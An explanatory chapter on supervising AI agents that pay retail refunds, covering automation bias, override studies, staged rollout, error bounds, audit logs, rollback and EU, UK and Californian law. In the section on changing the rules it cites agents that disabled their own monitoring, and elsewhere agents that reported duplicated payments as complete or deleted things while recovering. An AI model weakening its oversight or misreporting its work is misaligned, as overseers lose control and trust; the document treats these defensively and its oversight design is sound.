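As people gain experience, they tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

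Anthropic interprets experienced users' higher rate of interruptions as a change of method, from approving each step (a human in the loop) to monitoring the work and intervening when needed (a human on the loop). Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. The higher rate could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. When the company had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. The study didn't count the mistakes that went ahead while someone was watching, so it shows that experienced users keep supervising but not how well they do it.

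The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped on its own more often than users interrupted it. Some of its questions may have been unnecessary, and it may have failed to ask when it should have.

Anthropic points out that watching an AI system work suits programming because people can test code and undo changes before anyone depends on them. Mistaken refunds are harder to undo. The retailer's system pays a refund about every 35 seconds, and it has paid out $140 before an employee could open the photographs. A person watching the refunds may notice that those for toasters have tripled, but has almost no chance of stopping an individual wrong payment.

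### Trusting the software too much

A well-rested employee can also miss a mistake because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting evidence that contradicts it. The employee may overlook a problem that the software didn't flag, such as a photograph that shows a different lamp from the one on the order, or may refuse an honest customer's claim because the software wrongly recommended refusal. Either error can happen on the first claim of the day, so shorter queues won't eliminate them.

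According to the report, the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the screen design and whether people are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine of the studies it collected detected the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a stranger would commit another crime. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none.

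This gives some reason to expect the retailer's employees to do better than 13.6%, because Anthropic's testers had about as little at stake as those online workers. But incentives matter as well as realism. An employee who decides 160 claims a day, and whose manager tracks only that number, has the same reasons to hurry as an online worker, even though the work is real.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. It concludes that it is difficult to give such people useful help once they can see the system's answer. Most business software puts its reviewers in that position, since it is usually right and shows its recommendation at the top of the screen.

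### Managers who overrule good decisions

Field studies in retailing show managers making the opposite mistake. They often override the software's decisions on stock and prices, and much of the time they would have done better to accept them.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a chain that sells replacement car parts. Its software chose products to remove from particular stores, and merchants could override those choices. For about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in roughly 15% of stores, chosen at random, and followed the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A new part has little sales history for the software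 to learn from, so a merchant who talks to mechanics may know more about it.

Four accounting researchers reached similar conclusions from a car-parts retailer's records. According to their FM magazine article, *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode a recommendation when they probably shouldn't have, so nearly four in five overrides were probably mistakes. In about 10% of all decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved. Overrides helped most for new products and where demand was volatile.

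Pressure from other people accounted for some of the bad overrides. The owners of independent stores were wary of tying up cash in stock. When managers overrode the software for those stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and this often left a store without a part it would have sold. An employee on the phone with an angry customer is under similar pressure.

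*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into the stocking software but did not choose the stock levels themselves. Profitability was 4.92% higher with their changes than with the software alone. Adjusting the forecast may suit people better than overruling the final answer, because the software still calculates how much stock the forecast requires. The two experiments don't test that explanation, though, because they covered different decisions.

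Even a merchant with good information can make forecasts worse. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products, and they sell 120 and 100. A merchant who has heard about the first adds 15 to both. The squared error falls from 400 to 25 on the first product and rises from 0 to 225 on the second, so the total drops from 400 to 250. If the merchant also adds 15 to a third product that sells 100, the total becomes 475, and the software would have done better alone. In general, leaving aside any steady bias, people's changes reduce the error only if

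V + 2C < 0,

where V is the variance of their changes and C is the covariance between those changes and the software's errors. C is negative when people tend to push the forecast the right way. At the spare-parts chain, Kesavan and colleagues calculated V as 2,361 and C as −2,065, so the benefit outweighed the added noise. For growing products, the merchants cut the average squared error by more than half. For established ones they made almost no difference.

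Human supervision of prices is similarly uneven. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer that employed some of the researchers. An algorithm set a discount for each product in each country, and category managers could override it with a larger one. The managers followed fashion closely but gave each product the same discount in every country. In both experiments, the company blocked the overrides for a random group of products.

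The first experiment covered only overrides that the company's software predicted would do badly. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, yet profit rose by 237%. The percentage is probably so large because these products were earning very little. The second experiment covered the whole range of overrides, and blocking all of them had no clear effect on profit. Blocking only the half that the software had ranked in advance as better reduced profit, while blocking only the worse half seemed to raise it, though that result could have been chance. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, too short to show the cost of clothes still unsold at the end of the season.

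*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara from 2010 to 2013. A trial had shown that price recommendations from new software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But when Zara introduced the software widely, managers followed its recommendations in 61% of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4% where franchises ran them. Managers kept to their habit of cutting prices to clear the shelves, although revenue can be higher if some clothes remain unsold. They overrode the software more often when the stock seemed likely to last longer.

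When they had more prices to set, managers in countries where Zara owns its stores overrode the software more often and fell back on their old rule of thumb, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less often, perhaps leaving the harder problems to the program. A heavy workload can therefore lead to too many overrides or too few, depending on which a tired manager finds easier.

Merchants at one car-parts retailer overrode about half of the software's recommendations, while programmers approve 97% of an agent's requests. The merchants had opinions about their products and a reason to act on them, but a programmer approving a command mostly wants to get on with the work. The retailer could have some employees who often override the software and others who approve almost everything, so it needs to measure wrongful overrides as well as missed errors.

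The same reviewer can reduce errors on difficult claims, where the software is often wrong, and add errors on easy ones. Suppose an employee reviews 1,000 claims, and the software's proposed decision is wrong on 100 of them. If the employee corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones, the review fixes 60 errors and introduces 45. If only 20 of the proposed decisions are wrong, the same employee fixes 12 errors and introduces 49.

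### Making reviews catch more

Sending people fewer cases should help, but a company that merely halves the number of requests may gain little, since the catch rate in the tester study was only about 17% even early in a session. The remaining cases also need to be ones where a person can contribute something. At the spare-parts chain, the fifth of products with the highest gross margins produced about 97% of the net gain from human changes, while changes in three of the lower-margin tenths reduced profit. Limiting human changes to the three tenths with the highest margins would have delivered about 107% of the gain for less than a third of the work. The researchers identified those tenths after seeing the results, so the same rule would probably do a little worse in another year.

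The retailer already combines the steps of a refund into a single approval, but grouping too much together can also hide errors. If the agent presents 40 refunds as a single batch, an employee may read the first three and approve the rest without reading them. A sensible scope for each approval at the retailer is one complete decision about one customer.

To reduce automation bias, the retailer can show the evidence before the recommendation. The employee reads the customer's message, looks at the photographs and records a provisional decision before the software shows its recommendation. If the two differ, the employee looks at the evidence again. This prevents the recommendation from influencing how the employee first reads the evidence, but it takes longer. It may also encourage unnecessary overrides, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the software is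 right.

Zara's experience shows why a company should test such a change before relying on it. Zara first added a measure of revenue to the screen to draw managers' attention away from unsold stock, but this had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 percentage points more often. Zara didn't assign the changes at random, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchises with countries where the company owned the stores and managers had helped to design the screen. More agreement was useful at Zara because a trial had already shown that the software raised revenue. On a refund screen, a change that makes employees agree with the software more often could equally make their supervision worse.

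Planted cases would let the retailer tell the difference. Its software could add invented claims to the queue, such as one with a photograph of the wrong lamp, and block the payment if an employee approves one. It should also add good claims with a wrong recommendation to refuse, so that an employee can't score well by refusing everything. The retailer could show the recommendation first on a random half of the planted claims and last on the rest, to find out which order helps employees catch more errors and which leads them to spoil more good decisions.

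The estimate becomes more precise as the number of planted cases grows. If staff catch 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be from 46% to 74%. With 400 cases, the range narrows to 55% to 65%. Using 400 cases is practical for a whole team over several months, but not for judging one person. Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors more common. But employees may learn to recognise the fakes, so the retailer should base them on real errors and keep changing them.

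Planted cases show how well people review, but not how often the system is wrong. To estimate that, the retailer can have an experienced employee check a random sample of finished refunds without seeing who or what approved them. Checking 1,000 refunds a month at three minutes each takes 50 hours. If 2% are wrong, the sample contains about 20 bad payments, but an employee who catches 60% of errors will find only about 12. The retailer can estimate the full 20 by dividing 12 by 0.6, using the catch rate measured with the planted cases. These refunds have already been paid, but if most of the errors found involve the same courier, the retailer knows which claims to send to a person next month.

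## Widening, withdrawing and correcting the system's authority

After six months, the retailer estimates from monthly samples that fewer than 1% of the system's refunds are mistakes. At that rate, a $4 review now costs more than it saves, on average, for payments below $400, so the head of customer service wants to raise the system's limit from $200 to $400. About 6,000 claims a month fall in that range. The system's record on smaller refunds is only a rough guide to how it would handle them, because it has never paid one by itself and a higher limit may attract bigger frauds.

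### Four stages

Engineers usually introduce such a change in stages. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying past cases, then running simulations and tests in a sealed-off environment, then running the system without letting it act, and then holding a small live trial that can be reversed quickly. One New Zealand uses a less formal process for its marketing agent. The retailer uses four stages.

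| Stage | What the system does | What the retailer measures | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims | Decides old claims again | Decisions that an experienced employee judges wrong | Too many errors, so engineers fix the system and draw new claims |
| Shadow mode | Decides live claims alongside staff, but pays nothing | Disagreements with staff, missing records, needless escalations | A kind of error that the past claims did not contain |
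| Live trial | Decides a random 10% of claims from $200 to $400 | Wrong payments, complaints, double payments | Ten wrong payments in the first 500, or one refund to the wrong person |
| Wider use | Decides all claims up to $400 | Errors in random samples, catch rates on planted cases | More than 1% wrong in a monthly sample, or a new model |

If engineers adjust the system until it does well on 2,000 old claims, those claims no longer test it fairly, because its score partly reflects how closely they fitted it to them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore requires developers to freeze a new version before they draw the sample that tests it. If anyone uses the result to change the version, the changed version needs a new sample.

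In shadow mode, the system logs what it would have done while the existing process makes the real decision. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls this the most important discipline. Shadow mode reveals missing data, false escalations and corrections that employees make without recording them. For instance, an employee may know that one courier always scans parcels for the back building at the front door. The guide also advises companies to avoid autonomous payment. That is good advice for a firm with no gateway or ledger, but probably too cautious for a retailer that already caps each payment and the daily total.

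Shadow mode can't show how customers will react, because the system's decisions don't reach them. Dishonest customers, for example, will only start claiming $395 once they learn that the system approves claims of that size without human review. Measuring customers' reactions requires a live trial on randomly selected claims, because a trial on the easiest 10% would produce better results than wider use would.

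The figure of ten wrong payments comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is 1%, the retailer expects five errors in 500 payments, and ten or more would occur in only about 3% of trials. If the true rate is 3%, ten or more would occur in about 93% of trials. Both percentages assume that the employees who check the payments notice every error. The count can only rise, so staff can end the trial at the tenth error.

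A business can move a system back a stage without switching everything off. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes immediate removal, a return to shadow mode, and restriction to lower-risk settings. The retailer could keep the $400 limit for parcels the courier reported damaged and send all other claims over $200 back to staff.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose instead that the system pays 3,000 of these refunds and nobody finds a serious error. That sounds like proof of safety. But if the true error rate is ε, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. The largest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record is

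ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For 3,000 refunds it is 0.1%, so the clean record is compatible with 100 serious errors in every 100,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. It works for more than about 30 cases.

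The bound assumes that someone would have noticed any error. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the system's reviewers notice only a share *r* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(r × n). At r = 50%, it doubles to 200 errors in 100,000. At 13.6%, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be about 735 in 100,000.

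The rule also applies to subgroups, and drug-safety specialists use it this way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 150 of the 3,000 refunds were for furniture, the bound for furniture is 2%, so the retailer knows far less about furniture refunds than about refunds overall.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), from a company that sells a tool for controlling agents, rearranges the formula to calculate how many clean runs an agent needs before it may act alone. The tool had used a threshold of ten, which nobody had derived. Ten clean runs can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%, though the chance that the next run fails is probably much lower. It takes 59 clean runs to exclude a rate above 5%, 149 for 2%, and 598 for 0.5%. The tool also restarts its count after every rejection, so an agent that fails 2% of the time would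 need about 965 approvals on average to get 149 clean ones in a row.

Even these numbers are too low for most real cases. Refunds are not independent if one courier's faulty scanner affects 200 of them. And as long as employees approve each refund, a clean record partly reflects their work, since they may have been stopping bad payments that the system will make once they no longer review it. The company admits it knows no way to separate the system's performance from the employees' using its approval records alone. Shadow mode helps because it records what the system would have paid without correction.

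At an error rate of 0.1% per refund, the system would still make about six serious errors in a month of 6,000 refunds, and a month without any would be very rare. For some actions, no clean record is long enough to justify letting the system act alone. The company's tool never lets an agent run destructive commands or change access rights on its own, and the retailer treats refunds to a new bank account the same way.

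*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a method for the more usual case in which the record contains some errors. One model answers a question, and a second scores the answer. A release rule sets the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed, and people handle the tasks that fail. In a pilot, the software assigns each task a random score threshold, and an expert judges every answer that passes. The company then tests each rule statistically. Suppose it tolerates 5% errors, and experts judge 300 answers that one rule would release. Fifteen errors would be exactly 5%, but the rule passes at 95% confidence only if there are eight or fewer. When the company tests many rules, a bad one may pass by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. The company then uses the approved rule that automates the most tasks.

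On questions about financial reports, this raised the share of answers released without review from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgements accumulated, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of the questions. Cho and Sun also prove that the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so a system two percentage points better than the tolerance needs about four times as many judgements as one four points better.

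### What refused claims hide

Payments are easier to check than refusals. An empty box may later show that a paid claim was false, but usually nothing shows that a refused claim was honest. The customer may complain once and then shop elsewhere, but a dishonest customer might do the same.

Suppose staff decide 1,000 claims for missing parcels, paying 800 and refusing 200. Later evidence shows that 16 of the paid claims were false. The records don't show how many of the refused claims were honest, and a manager reading the monthly report could easily count all 200 as fraud prevented.

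A system that learns from such records can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose two early claims from a block of student flats were false, and the system now scores the whole block as risky. Employees see the score and refuse more claims from the flats. If the engineers then label refused claims as false when they train the next version, each refusal counts as further evidence against the students, even though nobody has investigated those claims.

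*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. Lenders have the same problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants misstates their accuracy for everyone who applies. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), doctors have a closely related problem they call verification bias, in which only the patients chosen for testing get a definite diagnosis.

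De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One difficulty is that if staff refused every claim from the flats, there are no paid claims from the flats to give extra weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has to assume "overlap" to get exact estimates. For the retailer, this means that every kind of claim has some chance of producing a visible outcome.

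A random audit creates that chance. The retailer picks 20 of the 200 refusals by lot and investigates them by asking the courier for the driver's location record and phoning the neighbours. If six of the 20 customers turn out to be honest, the retailer's best estimate is that it wrongly refused 60 customers, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 110. The selection has to be random because investigating only the refusals that customers dispute would miss honest customers who didn't dispute the decision.

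A lender can approve a few doubtful loans at random and see who repays. This works less well for refunds, because a customer who lied about a parcel will not admit it after receiving the money. To find out whether the claim was true, the retailer has to pay for an investigation as well as the refund.

Audits show whether individual decisions were right. To find out whether the higher limit is a good idea, the retailer needs a comparison group. It leaves a random tenth of its customers under the old $200 limit and compares refunds, complaints and later purchases between the groups. If fraud falls by a fifth in both groups after Christmas, the season is the likely cause. The retailer assigns customers rather than individual claims to the groups, because getting $390 within seconds today may change how a customer behaves next month. The comparison can't replace the audit, because the groups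 will look alike if the software and the staff miss the same frauds.

### What the decision log must hold

All of these checks depend on being able to reconstruct a case. For the $600 mirror that arrived broken, the log must contain at least the following.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message and photographs, the courier's report, the amount paid and earlier refunds, all as they stood at the time |
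| Rule version | Version 14 of the refund policy, and which rule applied |
| Model version | The model's exact version, its instructions and its list of tools |
| Proposal | Refund $600 to the original card |
| Approver | Who approved it, with what authority, when, and what the screen showed |
| Result | The payment system's confirmation, and later events such as a complaint |

The log has to store the inputs themselves, because a link to the order record shows only its current contents. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) points out that anyone with the stored inputs and the old policy can run the rules again and get the same answer. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the log must also keep its original output.

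*Brain API* (2026) describes a system that saves a full record of each decision, including the alternatives it considered. Its developers wrote six questions that an auditor might ask. The full record contained answers to all six, while an ordinary log of requests and verdicts contained answers to two. These scores mean little because the developers both wrote the questions and built the system, but the gap is real, since a log that contains only "allowed" omits the reason for the decision.

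Suppose the retailer tells an auditor that every refund over $200 in March had an employee's approval. Under the definition in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the auditor can check this claim only if the retailer specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. If an approval record is missing and nothing else proves a violation, the verdict is "undecidable", because assuming compliance would reward bad record-keeping. The audit also names the missing record.

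*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks companies to protect agents' logs against tampering. A common way to do this is to put a hash of the previous entry into each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the retailer should regularly store the latest one somewhere that person can't reach.

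### Stopping the system and repairing the damage

Any employee on shift can stop the system, but only a manager can restart it, and the manager has to record a reason. The stop takes effect at the gateway, which refuses new payments and holds any it has not yet sent. Payments already sent will still go through. The retailer should practise this procedure before an emergency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes tested rollback and monitoring a condition of full deployment. An improvised rollback can go wrong, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from the servers that were working.

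Restoring the old version corrects only future decisions. Lonkar notes that rollback can't undo irreversible actions outside the system. Suppose a faulty rule ran for a week in March, paying 900 refunds it should have referred to an employee and holding up 400 it should have paid. Because the log stores the rule version used for each decision, the retailer can list all 1,300 affected customers in minutes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of link between every outside effect and the record that justified it. Of the 435 works it examined, only 27 offered any form of rollback.

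The 400 delayed customers get their money and a $5 credit. The 900 are harder to put right because many of them were owed the refund anyway, and the retailer can't pull money out of a customer's bank account. It therefore reviews the largest payments, asks for some of them back and writes off the rest.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that a compensating action, taken to repair an earlier one, is a new operation with its own permissions and ways of failing. Four hundred payments in an afternoon is the kind of batch the limits are meant to catch, so it needs its own approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the policy specify the compensation alongside the action it permits. This is better than letting the agent improvise, because in the tests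 reported in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), some agents did harm by deleting things while trying to recover.

### Paying only once

Most failures are more routine than a faulty rule. For example, the gateway sends a request for a $140 refund and gets no response. The request may never have arrived, the response may have been lost, or the payment may still be going through. If the software tries again, it may refund the customer twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

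Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine language models on simulated services with faults that could cause an action to be carried out twice. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they first checked whether it had happened. When the first request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%. In nine out of ten cases with a duplicate, the model reported that the task was complete.

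Better models won't solve this, because the information they need doesn't exist yet when they check. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. The payment system carries out a request with a given label only once, however often it arrives. In Li's tests, offering keys on every kind of request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. When delays varied widely, a policy of waiting an hour before checking got 84% of tasks exactly right, compared with 92% with keys and no wait.

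The retailer's gateway therefore creates the key itself when it reserves the money in the ledger, and uses the same key for every retry. It shouldn't compute the key from the order and the amount. A customer who reports one broken $20 glass on Monday and another from the same order on Thursday is owed two refunds, but both would have the same key, which could block the second. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* warns of this problem.

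Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a repeated key returns the first result, and a repeated key with a different amount causes an error. But Stripe may drop keys once they are 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses one as new. A refund that appeared to fail on Saturday could go out twice if an employee retries it on Monday, so the gateway has to look up the original payment before any late retry.

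### Changing the rules

Anyone who can edit the limits can get around them, so changes to the policy need tighter control than any single payment.

At the retailer, whoever proposes a change writes down the reason, and the software gives the new version a number. The software then runs the tests at each limit's exact value, uses Cedar's comparison to report whether the new version permits more than the old one, and replays last month's claims. A second person with authority over the policy then approves that exact version. The approval screen should start with the consequences of the change, such as "The system would have paid 412 more claims, worth $118,000," because they are easier to judge than a changed line of code.

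Tightening a rule can be quicker than loosening it. A single manager may lower the limit to $100 on a Sunday night, and a second person reviews the change on Monday. At worst, the lower limit creates a queue of annoyed customers, whereas a hasty increase can lose money permanently.

The agent has no power to change its own permissions. This ban covers its instructions, list of tools, tests, log and monitoring as well as the policy file, because an agent could widen its authority by editing any of them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The retailer therefore enforces the ban through access rights rather than relying on the prompt.

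Lonkar's proposal still lets an agent draft a new version of itself but gives it no control over the tests. The frozen draft must improve a chosen objective by a useful margin and pass every mandatory check, and a high score can't make up for a forbidden permission. It must also stay close to a fixed reference version on the abilities the company wants to protect. If each draft were compared only with its predecessor and allowed to lose half a percentage point of accuracy, the tenth could pass every test and still be five points worse than the original. Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent.

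A new version also can't fully rely on evidence from the old one. Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only while the models and their settings stay the same, and the 3,000 clean refunds were issued by the earlier version. The retailer would never finish if it restarted at the first stage after every small edit, so it repeats only as much of the process as the change warrants. After correcting a date in one rule, it runs the tests and replays past claims. After switching to a new language model, it returns the system to shadow mode, even if the supplier describes the model as an upgrade, and the limit goes back to $200 until the new version's record justifies raising it.

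## Legal duties over automated decisions

The retailer chose all the limits described so far, but the law also restricts how far a company may leave some decisions to software. Most of these rules apply only when a decision has a serious effect on a particular person. Decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and welfare benefits often have such an effect, but reordering toasters, choosing a delivery route or issuing a routine $140 refund normally does not.

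Legal duties usually depend more on what is being decided than on the amount of money or the software. Suppose the retailer's refund agent also starts deciding which customers may pay for a $900 sofa in instalments. These are credit decisions, so the special rules probably apply, even though the agent and its tools have hardly changed. The rules would probably also apply if the agent began screening applications for warehouse jobs.

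Decisions about refunds can also be serious enough to trigger these legal duties. Banning a customer from the shop for suspected fraud is more serious than paying a claim, and so is refusing a large refund that the customer is legally owed. The retailer's authority table reduces this risk because it lets the software refuse a refund by itself only when the amount is more than the customer paid.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

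Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have a legal effect on that person or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to them. A company can therefore break the article even if nobody complains.

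Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the sofa example, the retailer could argue that an automated answer is necessary for the credit contract, but it would probably have to show more than convenience.

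The case, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a loan to a person the court calls OQ. The lender had received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When OQ asked about the data behind that information, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

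The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low, and the CJEU held that producing a score lenders relied on so heavily was itself an automated decision. On SCHUFA's view, an applicant might never have got an explanation, because SCHUFA had made no decision to explain and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

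The result depended on that factual finding about lenders, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. If banks had weighed the score against payslips and often lent to people with low scores, producing the same score might not have counted as a decision. A supplier's legal duties can therefore depend on its customers' habits, which the supplier may be unable to see. If the retailer sold its fraud scores to other shops, and they refused credit to nearly everyone with a bad score, the retailer might be the one making those decisions.

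### When a person has really made the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Recent laws in the UK and California deal with this more explicitly.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision there counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, distinguishes a reviewer who has discretion to change the decision from one who rubber-stamps it. The person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, according to *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, an article published by Chambers. An employee who checks refunds only after the system has paid them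 would not meet that test.

California's definition is more detailed. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes it, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who opens the customer's message and photographs before deciding on a $600 refund would probably qualify, but one who has ten seconds per claim probably would not, even with full authority to refuse.

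These definitions don't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of bad decisions. The testers who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands had the power to reject all of them. Approval rates wouldn't prove that a company's staff actually make the decisions, so planting bad cases to see whether staff catch them gives better evidence.

The UK has also loosened the underlying rule. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since 5 February 2026, a British lender has generally been able to let software refuse a loan without relying on an exception, provided it offers the required safeguards. A lender in the EU still needs one of the three exceptions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the UK rules remain stricter for especially sensitive data, such as health records.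 What counts as "meaningful" human involvement may still change. The UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for further legislation defining the term.

### California's rules from January 2027

California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" become binding on 1 January 2027, according to the state's privacy agency in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The term means software that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business has duties under the rules only if it uses the technology for a "significant decision". Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) lists decisions affecting finances, housing, education, employment or health care. The final rules dropped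 advertising, which an earlier draft had included. On this list, the rules seem not to cover ordinary refunds and stock orders, but they may cover decisions on instalment credit.

People can opt out of automated processing in some situations and ask how a business used the technology in a significant decision about them. But as the National Law Review explains, a business avoids these duties altogether if humans are involved enough in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer instead of offering an explanation and an opt-out. If the reviewer doesn't do the job properly, applicants lose those rights without getting a careful human decision.

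### Supervisors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, and adding a reviewer is less likely to avoid them. These duties can apply even when the software only makes recommendations and a person decides. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list also includes some insurance pricing and decisions on public benefits, but not ordinary refunds.

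The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that builds its own hiring software would be both.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must allow its supervisors to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. It must also let them disregard or reverse a result, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) adds that stopping should leave the system in a safe state.

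Suppose the retailer's software ranks 300 applicants for warehouse jobs and gives one of them 41 points out of 100. The hiring manager needs to know what the score measures and whether the software tends to underrate people who have taken time off work. The manager must also be able to override the ranking by putting that applicant on the shortlist, and to stop the software safely by switching off the ranking without losing the applications.

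Article 14 also requires that supervisors can remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the emphasis of this duty on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. A software supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving the hiring manager 20 seconds per applicant. The paper also questions whether authorities can easily enforce a duty of awareness. An inspector can check whether the manager took a course on automation bias, but not whether the manager was aware of it when making a decision.

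According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must report risks and incidents, and tell workers and other affected people that it is using the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the hiring manager, that should mean enough time to read the applications and permission to depart from the ranking, without being penalised for working slowly.

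Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

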